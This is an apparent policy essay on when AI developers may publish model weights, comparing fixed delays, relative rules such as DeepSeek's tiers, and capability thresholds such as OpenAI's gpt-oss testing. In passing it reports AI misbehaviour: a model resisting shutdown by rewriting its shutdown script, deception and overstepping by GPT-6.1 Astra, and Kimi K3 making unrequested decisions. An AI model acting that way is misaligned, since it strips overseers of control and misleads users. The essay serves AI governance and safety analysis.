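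The measured gap can depend on whether the frontier includes models that aren't generally available, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected cyber defenders. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, scored 41 percent, and the later Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent. For attacks of this kind, a clock that started only once a generally available model reached the same level would have started too late.

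### Short gaps and narrow leads

An average also hides the shortest lags. From July to September 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best released closed model on Epoch's index. Raschka counts a lag of 71 days for the same model, still well under Epoch's average. Epoch's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months describes the uncertainty in the average, not the range of individual lags, which ran from zero to 14 months in the same data.

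Short lags matter most for an emergency halt, because publishing a single model's weights can be enough to make a halt impossible. A halt planned around the average lag will come too late whenever an open-weight model catches up faster than usual.

A general index can also understate an open-weight model's ability in one dangerous field. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2's lag was two months shorter in cyber than overall. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known security flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench. So a model six or seven months behind on a combined index can still lead at one part of a cyberattack.

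None of these studies estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones on biological weapons. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its cyber results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured how readily and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct.

### What a lag of this size means for a halt

The slowest steps on record at Anthropic and OpenAI add up to a little over four months from the first sign of trouble to the last shutdown. A halt at that pace, begun the day Fable 5.1 launched, would have finished about two months too late, because anyone could download a model with equal general ability after 64 days. If the halt had begun the day Mythos 5 launched, it would have finished roughly three weeks before an open-weight model matched Mythos 5's hacking ability.

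A developer that looks for dangers before launch would have more time in both cases, but a government or outside tester that first sees a model at launch has only the measured lag.

The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a halt can keep a capability out of use. It matters much less when the halt responds to a fault in one company's model, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, because a rival model with equal benchmark scores might not share that fault.

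Researchers can measure each of these lags only after an open-weight model has caught up. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with a score of 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody knows yet when an open-weight model will reach that score, so a developer that sets a release delay today has to guess how long closed models' lead will last.

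## Publishing weights after a fixed delay

A fixed delay requires only a starting event and a length of time, not an estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A complete rule also specifies who monitors the model during the delay, who may extend it, and whether the weights are released automatically at the end or only if someone approves.

Suppose a developer opens a hosted service on March 1 and is due to publish the model's weights six months later. Until September 1, it keeps the weights private, checks its logs for misuse and gives outside testers access. In August, a tester reports that the model hides its mistakes. If the rule allows extensions, a named person or board can move the date to December 1 and ask for more tests. If it doesn't, the developer publishes the weights on September 1, and the report serves only as a warning to people who download them.

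### GPT-2 in four sizes

In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model of 1.5 billion on November 5. Larger versions wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI worried more about their misuse. Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that staggering the releases allowed time to analyse risks and to apply lessons from the small versions to the large ones.

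OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August 2019, describes how four outside research institutions used the delay to analyse the full model before its publication. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could misuse the model, and the University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model. OpenAI planned to publish the full model in a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

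The findings did not change OpenAI's release plan. Readers in Cornell's study gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites this small difference as a reason to publish. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Defences were not ready either. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

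After nine months, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was weak reassurance, because OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies.

OpenAI also could not stop others from replicating GPT-2. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, replicated the model that month, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Other developers had released larger language models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a full staged release. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and would have to create them if none existed.

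The example did not set a standard delay. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) defines staged release as gradual release "over a predetermined amount of time", but finds no agreed time frame. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and a leak can end the wait much sooner.

### The comparison with software flaws

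Delayed publication is an older practice in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software tells the affected companies first and sets a date for publishing the details. When Google found an attack on SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, it announced the attack but said it would wait 90 days before publishing the working code, to give people time to stop using SHA-1. The deadline is automatic to pressure companies that might otherwise leave the flaw unfixed.

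AI safety researchers have considered a similar procedure for model weights. Before publication, the developer, a government or a third party would test the model for serious new harms it makes possible. The testers would need at least the tools that future users will have, including fine-tuning and access to the best closed models. They would report the harms they found to people who could guard against them, such as companies that make synthetic DNA. The developer could publish the weights once those protections were in place, or immediately if the model added no significant danger. If nobody could guard against the dangers, the developer would never publish the weights.

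This procedure drops the deadline. If protection takes ten years, the weights stay unpublished for that long, so the comparison with software supports a condition for publication rather than a fixed delay. The change is reasonable because no single company can protect the world against engineered viruses, and a model may also help with attacks that nobody thought to test for. A software company, by contrast, can often repair a flaw within weeks, and the published details then do little harm to customers who have installed the repair.

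Without a deadline, the companies that need to prepare have less reason to hurry, and they could block publication forever by doing nothing. Governments might have to fine them for delay. A finished safety check can also go out of date. Weights that are harmless in combination with this year's closed models may become dangerous in combination with next year's, or after someone discovers a better way to fine-tune them.

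### The 2024 proposal for small delays

In March 2024 the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a group of 23 researchers and policy specialists, advised the US Commerce Department on how to treat open-weight models. Its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Open Foundation AI Models*, published through the Institute for Advanced Study, objects to models "released immediately or rapidly after training". The group argues that fast publication reduces developers' ability to monitor and prevent misuse, and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

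The group recommends "precautionary friction", by which it means "small delays and testing appropriately calibrated to the risk of release". It prefers this to wholesale restrictions and wants a strong bias towards openness. It does not specify a number of months or who could extend the delay. A delay calibrated to risk would vary from model to model, so someone would have to assess each model before setting its release date.

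The AI Policy and Governance Working Group is more specific about what should happen during the wait. It wants guidance on testing before deployment, before publication of the weights, and after deployment. It also proposes a shared database of faults, modelled on the one security researchers use for software, so that developers of similar models can check for the same problem. A fault that users find in one company's hosted model could then lead another company to postpone publishing its weights.

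### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and promised the full weights by July 27 (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Willison confirmed on July 27 that Moonshot had published them, in files totalling 1.56 terabytes (*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

Safety does not appear to have been a reason for the delay. In its announcement, Moonshot explains the delay as time to work out technical details with the companies that would host the model and the people who maintain open-source software for running it. It mentions no safety test that K3 had to pass and no finding that would stop publication. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that the announcement contains almost nothing about risks, and that Moonshot did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review. A full 30-day review starting at launch would still have ended after the weights were released.

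Moonshot listed as a limitation that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a minor problem or an unclear instruction. It advised users to give the model stricter instructions. This behavior is similar to, but milder than, the overstepping that contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Outside testers had little time before the release. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary results on July 23, four days before the weights came out. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into a simulated network, and Moonshot published on schedule. UK AISI planned to run its usual cyber tests on K3 only once the weights were public, and Moonshot released its technical report together with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). A longer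 wait would have helped testers more if Moonshot had also given them the weights and the report privately.

Moonshot had a commercial reason not to delay publishing its weights, because waiting would have prolonged its shortage of computing capacity. Three days after launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded that capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that publishing the weights would let Moonshot draw on computers that other companies had already bought.

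### xAI's promises

Elon Musk's company xAI publishes the weights of some of its older models after launching newer ones. It has met some of its promised release dates and missed at least one.

| Model | What Musk promised | When xAI published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | On March 11, 2024: within a week | March 17, 2024 |
| Grok 2 | In early 2025: once Grok 3 was complete | August 2025 |
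| Grok 3 | In August 2025: in about six months | Still unpublished in July 2026 |

TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* describes a general plan to publish each model after completing the next one, and the promise for Grok 2 followed that plan. xAI unveiled Grok 3 in February 2025 and published the weights of Grok 2 about six months later. Musk called the published model Grok 2.5, but its entry in the European Open Source AI Index, *Grok 2*, uses the older name.

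Musk promised that xAI would open-source Grok 3 "in about 6 months", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. That meant around February 2026, a year after Grok 3 launched. When asked that month whether xAI would still publish the model, Musk answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). The evidence that xAI missed the date is a summary of a Reddit discussion, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, from July 2026.

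Missing this date did not make a halt harder, because xAI can still shut Grok 3 down while its weights are unpublished. A fixed delay meant as a safety rule would set the earliest date on which a company may publish. The promises from xAI and Moonshot, worded as "by July 27" and "in about six months", only told the public when to expect the weights, and both companies could have published earlier without breaking their word. These cases therefore show how well companies keep to a schedule, but they are weak evidence about whether a company would accept a delay it did not want.

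### Choosing the event that starts the clock

The amount of observation a six-month delay allows depends heavily on when the delay starts. In its objection to fast release, the working group counts time from the end of training. Outsiders cannot see that date, and it is often unclear because developers keep refining a model after the main training run. The months before launch would also add little observation unless staff spent them looking for dangers.

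A hosted launch has a public date and brings in users, who find faults the staff missed. But a company could start the delay with a preview that hardly anyone can use. Even K3's public launch had some of this problem. Mowshowitz reports that access was spotty in the first days and few people had managed to try the model. A rule could prevent this by starting the delay only when the service is open to the general public and working reliably.

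The published weights also have to be the same version that people have been observing during the delay. Suppose a developer launches a model in March, replaces it with an improved version in August, and publishes the improved weights in September. Users have had six months with the service but only one with the published version. The delay should restart after any substantial change, though someone would have to decide which changes are substantial.

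xAI's practice of waiting for a successor means that the company usually has a stronger model by the time it publishes the older one. However, the length of the wait then depends on the company's product schedule. If the successor takes two months, so does the delay. "Complete" is also too vague to start a clock, since only the company knows when it considers a model finished.

OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, so it could learn from each version before publishing the next. Those lessons apply only if the larger model behaves like the smaller one. Larger models can have abilities that smaller ones lack, and OpenAI partly addressed that risk by having its partners study the full version.

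A reliable public launch, after serious testing, is probably the best event to start the delay from if the aim is to keep a halt possible. Users then have the whole delay to find problems the tests missed, and everyone can see when the delay began.

### Who decides when the time is up

If publication is automatic, the developer decides whether to publish at the start of the delay, when it knows least about the model. Testers and users may then spend months gathering evidence that cannot change the decision. OpenAI kept the decision open with GPT-2. Moonshot could still have cancelled K3's publication, but Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) was already counting down to July 27, and 230 people had registered their interest. Each such public commitment makes it harder for a developer to change its mind.

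A better rule would set a minimum wait and then require someone to approve publication. A developer deciding whether to approve its own model would have to weigh a possible danger against its sales and reputation. Bommasani, Hudson, Adeli and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, suggest a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors. The board would choose who gets early access to a model, so testers could report unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

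Such a board would be well placed to judge whether a model needed more time, because it would know who had tested the model and what they had found. But choosing testers is a much smaller power than postponing a release, so the board would also need authority over the publication date to keep a halt possible.

Supporters of open-weight models could reasonably fear that a cautious board would extend every delay forever. One safeguard would be to make each extension temporary and require the board to name the danger it was investigating. The weights would stay closed while the board investigated, and it would have to justify any further extension.

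### The same months, a larger step

A fixed number of months also covers a larger step in capability when progress speeds up. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every d months, it grows during a delay of D months by a factor of:

2^(D/d)

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 2.1 during a six-month delay. If progress became twice as fast, cutting the doubling time to 2.75 months, it would grow by a factor of about 4.5. Mowshowitz similarly says that the gap between K3 and closed models had shrunk in months, "but the months are denser now", meaning that each month brings more progress.

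Suppose a developer launches a new model every six months and publishes each model's weights six months after its launch. If AI progress speeds up, testers still have six months to examine each model, but each is a much bigger jump from the last one they studied. They are more likely to encounter abilities they have no tests for, so detecting those abilities may take longer.

Shortening the delay would not solve this. Holding the step at 2.1 times would mean cutting the wait to three months, but a halt at the slowest recorded pace takes a little over four. People have to hold meetings, check evidence and find every running copy, and much of that work does not speed up when models improve faster. A delay meant to allow a halt should be long enough for this work, and it may need to grow if models become harder to test.

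Faster progress has one advantage under a fixed delay. By the time the weights come out, the best closed models are further ahead, and defenders who can use them have a bigger lead over attackers who rely on the published model.

### Why a date is still attractive

The best reason to use a fixed delay is that anyone can check it. K3's launch date and promised publication date were on public pages, and on July 27 anyone could see whether the files were there. Anyone could also see that xAI had missed its date for Grok 3. By comparison, estimates of GLM-5.2's lag ranged from two to seven months, depending on the test. A company that wanted to publish early could choose the most convenient of those estimates, but under a fixed delay it could not argue that six months had passed after only four.

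A fixed date is also harder to game than a test score, because a developer can't change the date by training the model differently. The developer could still manipulate the event that starts the delay, or publish a different model from the one it hosted. To help prevent a swap, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights at launch, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the weights are altered but doesn't reveal them. Once the weights were released, anyone could recompute the code and compare. An inspector would still have to confirm that the hosted service had been running that file.

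## Publishing weights only when a model trails the best existing ones

A fixed delay is the same for the most capable model and for one that is years behind. A relative rule instead depends on how a model compares with existing ones. The two comparisons developers use are with the best closed model and with the best model that anyone can already download.

Whether a model must trail the best closed model or the best open-weight model matters when its capability falls between the two. Suppose that on a test of hacking ability the best closed model scores 110, the best open-weight model scores 100, and a developer's new model scores 104. The developer may publish the weights if the new model only has to trail the best closed model, but not if it has to trail the best open-weight model.

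### Comparing with the best closed model

The argument for this comparison is that developers may learn of a danger from a stronger hosted model before anyone publishes the weights of a weaker one. If a hosted model that scores 110 lets amateurs break into hospital networks, its provider can notice the attacks and withdraw it, and other developers can then keep similar weights private. If the stronger model has been in use for months without such problems, that is some evidence that a weaker one is safe to publish. The evidence is limited, though, because the hosted model had classifiers and account bans to prevent misuse, which downloaded copies of the weaker one will lack.

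Safeguards also complicate the comparison. If a developer tests a rival's closed model with the rival's classifiers on, that model scores too low, and the developer's own model looks closer to the frontier than it is. Under a relative rule, this error makes the developer more cautious about publishing. Scores from tests without safeguards, such as CAISI's, would put the developer's model further behind, so the developer could publish it more readily.

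### Comparing with the best downloadable model

The argument for this comparison is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what already available models and tools make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

In a hypothetical example, criminals will use open-weight models for 50 serious break-ins next year if a developer keeps its new model private, and for 51 if it publishes the weights. They might use the new model in 20 of the 51, but they would have carried out 19 of those with another model, so the marginal risk of publishing is one break-in.

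Once weights that score 100 are public, nobody can halt hacking ability up to that level, so publishing a model that scores 95 does not make a halt any harder. Publishing the model that scores 104 does, because ability between 100 and 104 can then no longer be halted, even though the model trails the best closed one. As long as closed models lead, requiring a model to trail the best downloadable model is therefore stricter than requiring it to trail the best closed one.

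A developer can also use both comparisons, as OpenAI did when it assessed gpt-oss in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025).

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention in the model's system card of safety testing before release. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that requires such testing and uses both comparisons.

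It covers four fields of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model

DeepSeek ranks each model in each field and ignores its overall benchmark ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that trails the best ones on average can still lead in one dangerous field, as GLM-5.3 did on one hacking test.

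In each field, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest model available for download at the time and with a set of leading closed models that outsiders can use through an API. Unreleased models do not count. The result puts the new model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Position in the risk field | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A standard safety assessment |
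| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safety measures, and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

In the hacking example, a model that scores 95 falls in L1, one that scores 104 in L2, and one that scores 112 in L3. A high rating in one field is enough to hold back the weights. A model rated L1 in three fields and L3 for cyberattacks needs the safety margin for cyberattacks before DeepSeek can publish its weights.

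A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable, and a red-line analysis examines how close the model comes to it. 程 reports that at L2, DeepSeek must also apply its safety measures strictly and prefer those that still work after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data is one such measure, because it shapes the weights. DeepSeek must also consider releasing an L2 model in stages.

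At L3, DeepSeek may publish only if the analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has recorded that margin internally. This makes the top tier work more like a fixed threshold than a relative rule. A model could beat every closed model at hacking and still be eligible for publication, as long as DeepSeek judged that the remaining risk was far enough below the red line.

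The tests behind these ratings assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Tendency matters because a model that is able to deceive people differs from one that is also inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

Before publishing any model's weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the safeguards of its hosted service, since people who download the weights will not have those safeguards. In Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro 0813, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Testing only the guarded version would have understated how often the downloaded model might do this.

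DeepSeek's ethics committee has to approve the publication of any L2 or L3 weights. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of those that manage its release.

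If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If it releases the model, the model card (the document published with a model) must name the risks DeepSeek evaluated, summarise the results and give the reasons for the release.

### What DeepSeek leaves to judgement

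DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, so it has to decide when one model "matches" another, which is difficult when scores are close. If a new model scored just below the best closed one in a risk field, a statistical test like Epoch AI's might put it in L3, while a plain comparison of scores would put it in L2.

A model's classification also depends on which closed models the developer compares it with. Kimi K3.1 Pro was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's cyber tests. If DeepSeek had built K3.1 Pro, the model would have fallen in L3 for cyberattacks if DeepSeek counted Mythos 5 among the leading closed models, but in L2 if it counted only newer and stronger ones.

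The tiers also depend on closed models leading in every field. On the hacking test where GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models, a new model could score below GLM-5.3 but above both closed models. If those two were the closed models used for comparison, the new model would meet the definitions of both L1 and L3.

It is also unclear how much a model's behaviour affects its tier. 程 defines an L1 model as having lower risk than the strongest open-weight model, while 刘 defines it as having weaker capabilities. The difference could decide how DeepSeek treats a model like V4 Pro 0813. Concordia found that its dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the leading open-weight and closed models in all five fields tested, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026). Judged on capability alone, it would be an L1 model, and DeepSeek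 could publish it under standard procedures despite its resistance to shutdown. If the rating included behaviour, the model might be placed in a higher tier for loss of control.

Nobody outside DeepSeek will be able to check the safety margin at L3. DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full analysis, and 程 notes that the industry has not yet solved the problem of quantifying such a margin. The committee is mostly DeepSeek staff, including people from the product team, who have reasons to want a release. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. The policy was two days old on December 5, so it had no record of stopping a release.

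### How Thinking Machines decided to publish Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company founded by Mira Murati, launched its Inkling model on July 15, 2026, and published the weights the same day. It had first judged the model by comparison, mainly with existing open-weight models.

Inkling clearly trailed the best existing models in general ability. Willison quotes Thinking Machines' statement that Inkling was not the strongest model available, "open or closed". On a test of command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8 percent, against 82.7 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and 84.6 for Claude Fable 5, according to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

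Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling could make existing harmful abilities easier to use, because the model accepts images and audio, is easy to customise and is widely accessible.

The internal tests had three parts. The first tested what Inkling knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second consisted of harmful requests, including some where the model could use software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In all three, Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

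Four outside organisations tested the model before release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect when it was being tested.

Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst that others could do with Inkling's weights, and tested versions of the model with its refusals suppressed. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. For loss of control, it instead compared Inkling with the most capable public models and found it "materially below frontier capabilities."

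This process was more thorough than Moonshot's with Kimi K3, because the testers had access while Thinking Machines could still cancel the release. But the company made the final judgement about its own product, and it gave no figure for how much added risk would be "material". The benchmark table in the model card includes no test of hacking or weapons. Its safety scores measure how a model responds to harmful requests, so they offer little reassurance about weights that users can fine-tune.

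The audio results show why the company was right to look beyond overall rank. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 56.6 percent on one audio test, compared with 30.4 percent for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, the only open-weight model from another company with a score on that test. So Inkling may have offered new help to a criminal searching recorded phone calls for blackmail material, even though it offered little new help to one writing attack code.

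A smaller model can also add risk, even if it scores no higher than existing ones. Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling-Small on July 30, and it scored 40 on a general index against Inkling's 41. The compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory and four high-end Nvidia chips, while the compressed Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes and can run on one. More people can afford to run Inkling-Small themselves, so a halt order to hosting companies would reach a smaller share of its copies. A rule based only on scores would not account for this risk.

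Thinking Machines first released its next model in hosted form. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated November 5, offers the model with closed weights and says the weights will be published the following week, once outside safety testing is complete. Until then, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's platform, Tinker, but could not download the result, so Thinking Machines could still shut down every copy.

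Under that plan, the hosted stage would last ten days at most, and the company announced the timing before the testers had finished. The step was also larger than it had been with Inkling. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the new model scored 18 points higher than Inkling-Small on an updated index and would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. Thinking Machines says that hosted stages should not lead automatically to publication, but it has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step or what should stop the process.

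### Why second place guarantees no time

A model can fall behind the best existing one before anyone has had long to study either of them. Suppose a company launches a hosted model on March 1 that scores 100, higher than any other model. Its rule allows it to publish the weights once a closed model does better. On March 11, a rival launches a hosted model that scores 101, so the company may publish its weights only ten days after launch.

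The main argument for comparing with closed models fails here, because customers have only just started using the rival's stronger model and it cannot have revealed any danger first. Ten days would have been enough for the US government's order against Claude Fable 5, but a halt at the slowest recorded pace would take a little over four months.

The company might not need a rival's model to be ahead to meet its rule, if the rule counts its own closed models. It could launch two models on the same morning, one scoring 110 and the other 108, and publish the weights of the weaker one that afternoon.

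Requiring a wide gap in ability helps, but the time it provides depends on how fast AI is improving. If task length again doubles every d months, and the leading model can handle tasks r times as long as the one awaiting publication, the weaker model trails by:

d × log₂(r) months

A rule could allow a model's weights to be published only once the leading model can handle tasks 1.5 times as long. If the length of tasks that leading models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, the wait would be 3.2 months. If progress became twice as fast, the wait would fall to 1.6 months. Under a fixed delay, the wait would stay the same and faster progress would widen the gap in ability.

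A better relative rule would allow publication only after a closed model at least as capable in every risk field had been in public use for a set period, such as six months. In the March example, the company would have to wait until September 11. Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro's general score, came out on September 1, 2026. If it also matched K3.1 Pro in every risk field, Moonshot could not have published K3.1 Pro before March 1, 2027.

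This combined rule would restrict weaker models less than a fixed delay does. A developer whose new model only matched closed models from a year earlier could publish it at once, because those abilities would already have been in the world for a year. DeepSeek's tiers contain no such waiting period, so an L2 model could go public as soon as the tests were complete and the committee had approved it.

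### How each release raises the bar

In the earlier example, the best open-weight model scores 100 and the best closed model scores 110. If a developer meets the L2 conditions and publishes a model that scores 108, that model becomes the strongest anyone can download, so DeepSeek's comparison then starts from 108.

The day before, a model that scored 105 would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Now it is an L1 model, and DeepSeek can publish it under standard procedures, although nobody has learned anything new about whether such a model is safe. The range of scores that get L2's extra scrutiny has also shrunk from ten points to two, and it will stay that narrow until a better closed model comes out.

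Publishing a stronger model raises the capability limit for later releases, and the limit cannot come back down. If testers discover a month later that the published model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, nobody can recall it, and it remains the strongest downloadable model. A developer that applied the rule mechanically would go on treating slightly weaker models as routine releases.

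A relative rule also applies the same way however carefully the developer of the strongest model tested it. DeepSeek released V3.2 with no reported safety tests, yet anyone comparing models in December 2025 would have had to include it. If every other developer follows a relative rule, the least careful one can determine what they all treat as normal.

A series of small steps can also raise the capability of downloadable models, even if every developer is careful. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 100, and developers agree that a model up to 3 points above the current best adds no material risk. They then publish models that score 103, 106, 109 and 112, each of which passes the test. The best downloadable score has risen by 12 points, although nobody decided that a 12-point rise was acceptable.

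A developer's own releases can become part of the comparison. Two weeks after Inkling was published, Inkling-Small's model card listed it among the open-weight models for comparison. The two models have similar scores, so that step was small. Published models also help developers build the next ones. Thinking Machines used data generated by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

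One way to limit the climb is to compare every new model with the best one that was downloadable on a fixed date, so that the comparison captures the total of many small steps. DeepSeek's policy partly does this by recording a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. But recording the total doesn't stop it from growing, and DeepSeek has announced no limit.

The red-line analysis could provide that limit, because a red line doesn't move when other developers publish models. But DeepSeek requires the analysis only at L2 and L3. Once another company has published a model that crosses a red line, a slightly weaker model that also crosses it would fall in L1 and need no red-line analysis. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring the analysis at every tier.

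### When withholding a model prevents little

Supporters of relative rules have a good reply to the problem of the rising bar. If anyone can already download a model that scores 108, withholding one that scores 105 protects almost nobody. It also deprives people of a useful model. DeepSeek's policy, for example, cites the benefit to security teams, which can run open-weight models on their own machines to defend their networks.

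The reply holds when the existing model is downloadable, at least as capable in every dangerous field, and no harder to run or fine-tune. Inkling's release fits these conditions fairly well for coding, because GLM-5.2 was already available and scored higher. Inkling-Small's release fits them less well, because the model needs much less hardware.

This reply is also weaker when the danger lies in how a model behaves. A model that resists shutdown can cause accidents for people who never meant to misuse it, even if they could have downloaded a better-behaved one. Withholding the faulty model would prevent those accidents.

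The reply fails if "what others already offer" includes closed models. Anthropic cited GPT-5.5 when it objected to the June order against Fable 5, but GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so a broader order could have stopped it too. If a developer had published the weights of an equally capable model because OpenAI already offered that capability, no order could have reached every copy.

It also fails when others are expected to publish a capability but have not yet done so. Suppose two developers each hold an unpublished model scoring 108. Each expects the other to publish next month, concludes that its own release would make little difference, and goes ahead. Both predictions come true, but if both developers had waited, models at that level could still have been halted.

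## Publishing weights only below a fixed capability threshold

Under a fixed threshold, both of those developers would get the same answer, because the answer depends only on how dangerous a model is, not on what rivals have published or are about to publish.

### How the rule works

A developer first names a harm, such as a person with no scientific training making a known pathogen, then states how much a model would have to help to make that harm likely. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats, compared with what they could do without it.

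Developers test skills that a real attacker would need, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, because asking novices to make a pathogen would be irresponsible. They then choose scores that would suggest the model is near the capability threshold.

The developer then tests the model in the most dangerous form an attacker could give it. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) argued that malicious users could fine-tune an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so testing should include such changes. If the modified model stays below the threshold, the developer can publish the weights. If it doesn't, the developer can still offer the model as a hosted service with safeguards. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent as a hosted product while treating its biology capability as "High".

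### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In July 2025, days before OpenAI planned to publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, chief executive Sam Altman postponed the release without giving a new date. The delay was for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, a research head at OpenAI, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that the company could not retire the model later as it can a hosted one.

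The model was gpt-oss, which came in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers used worst-case fine-tuning on the larger one, training it to be as dangerous as they could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing but cannot build such a model from scratch.

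The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests by rewarding it for complying, until it refused almost nothing. It kept its general abilities after this training. They then tried to make it better at biology and hacking.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while reasoning and gave it expert material on laboratory work. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in experiments, so OpenAI had another of its models, o3, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the research paper compare the results with human scores.

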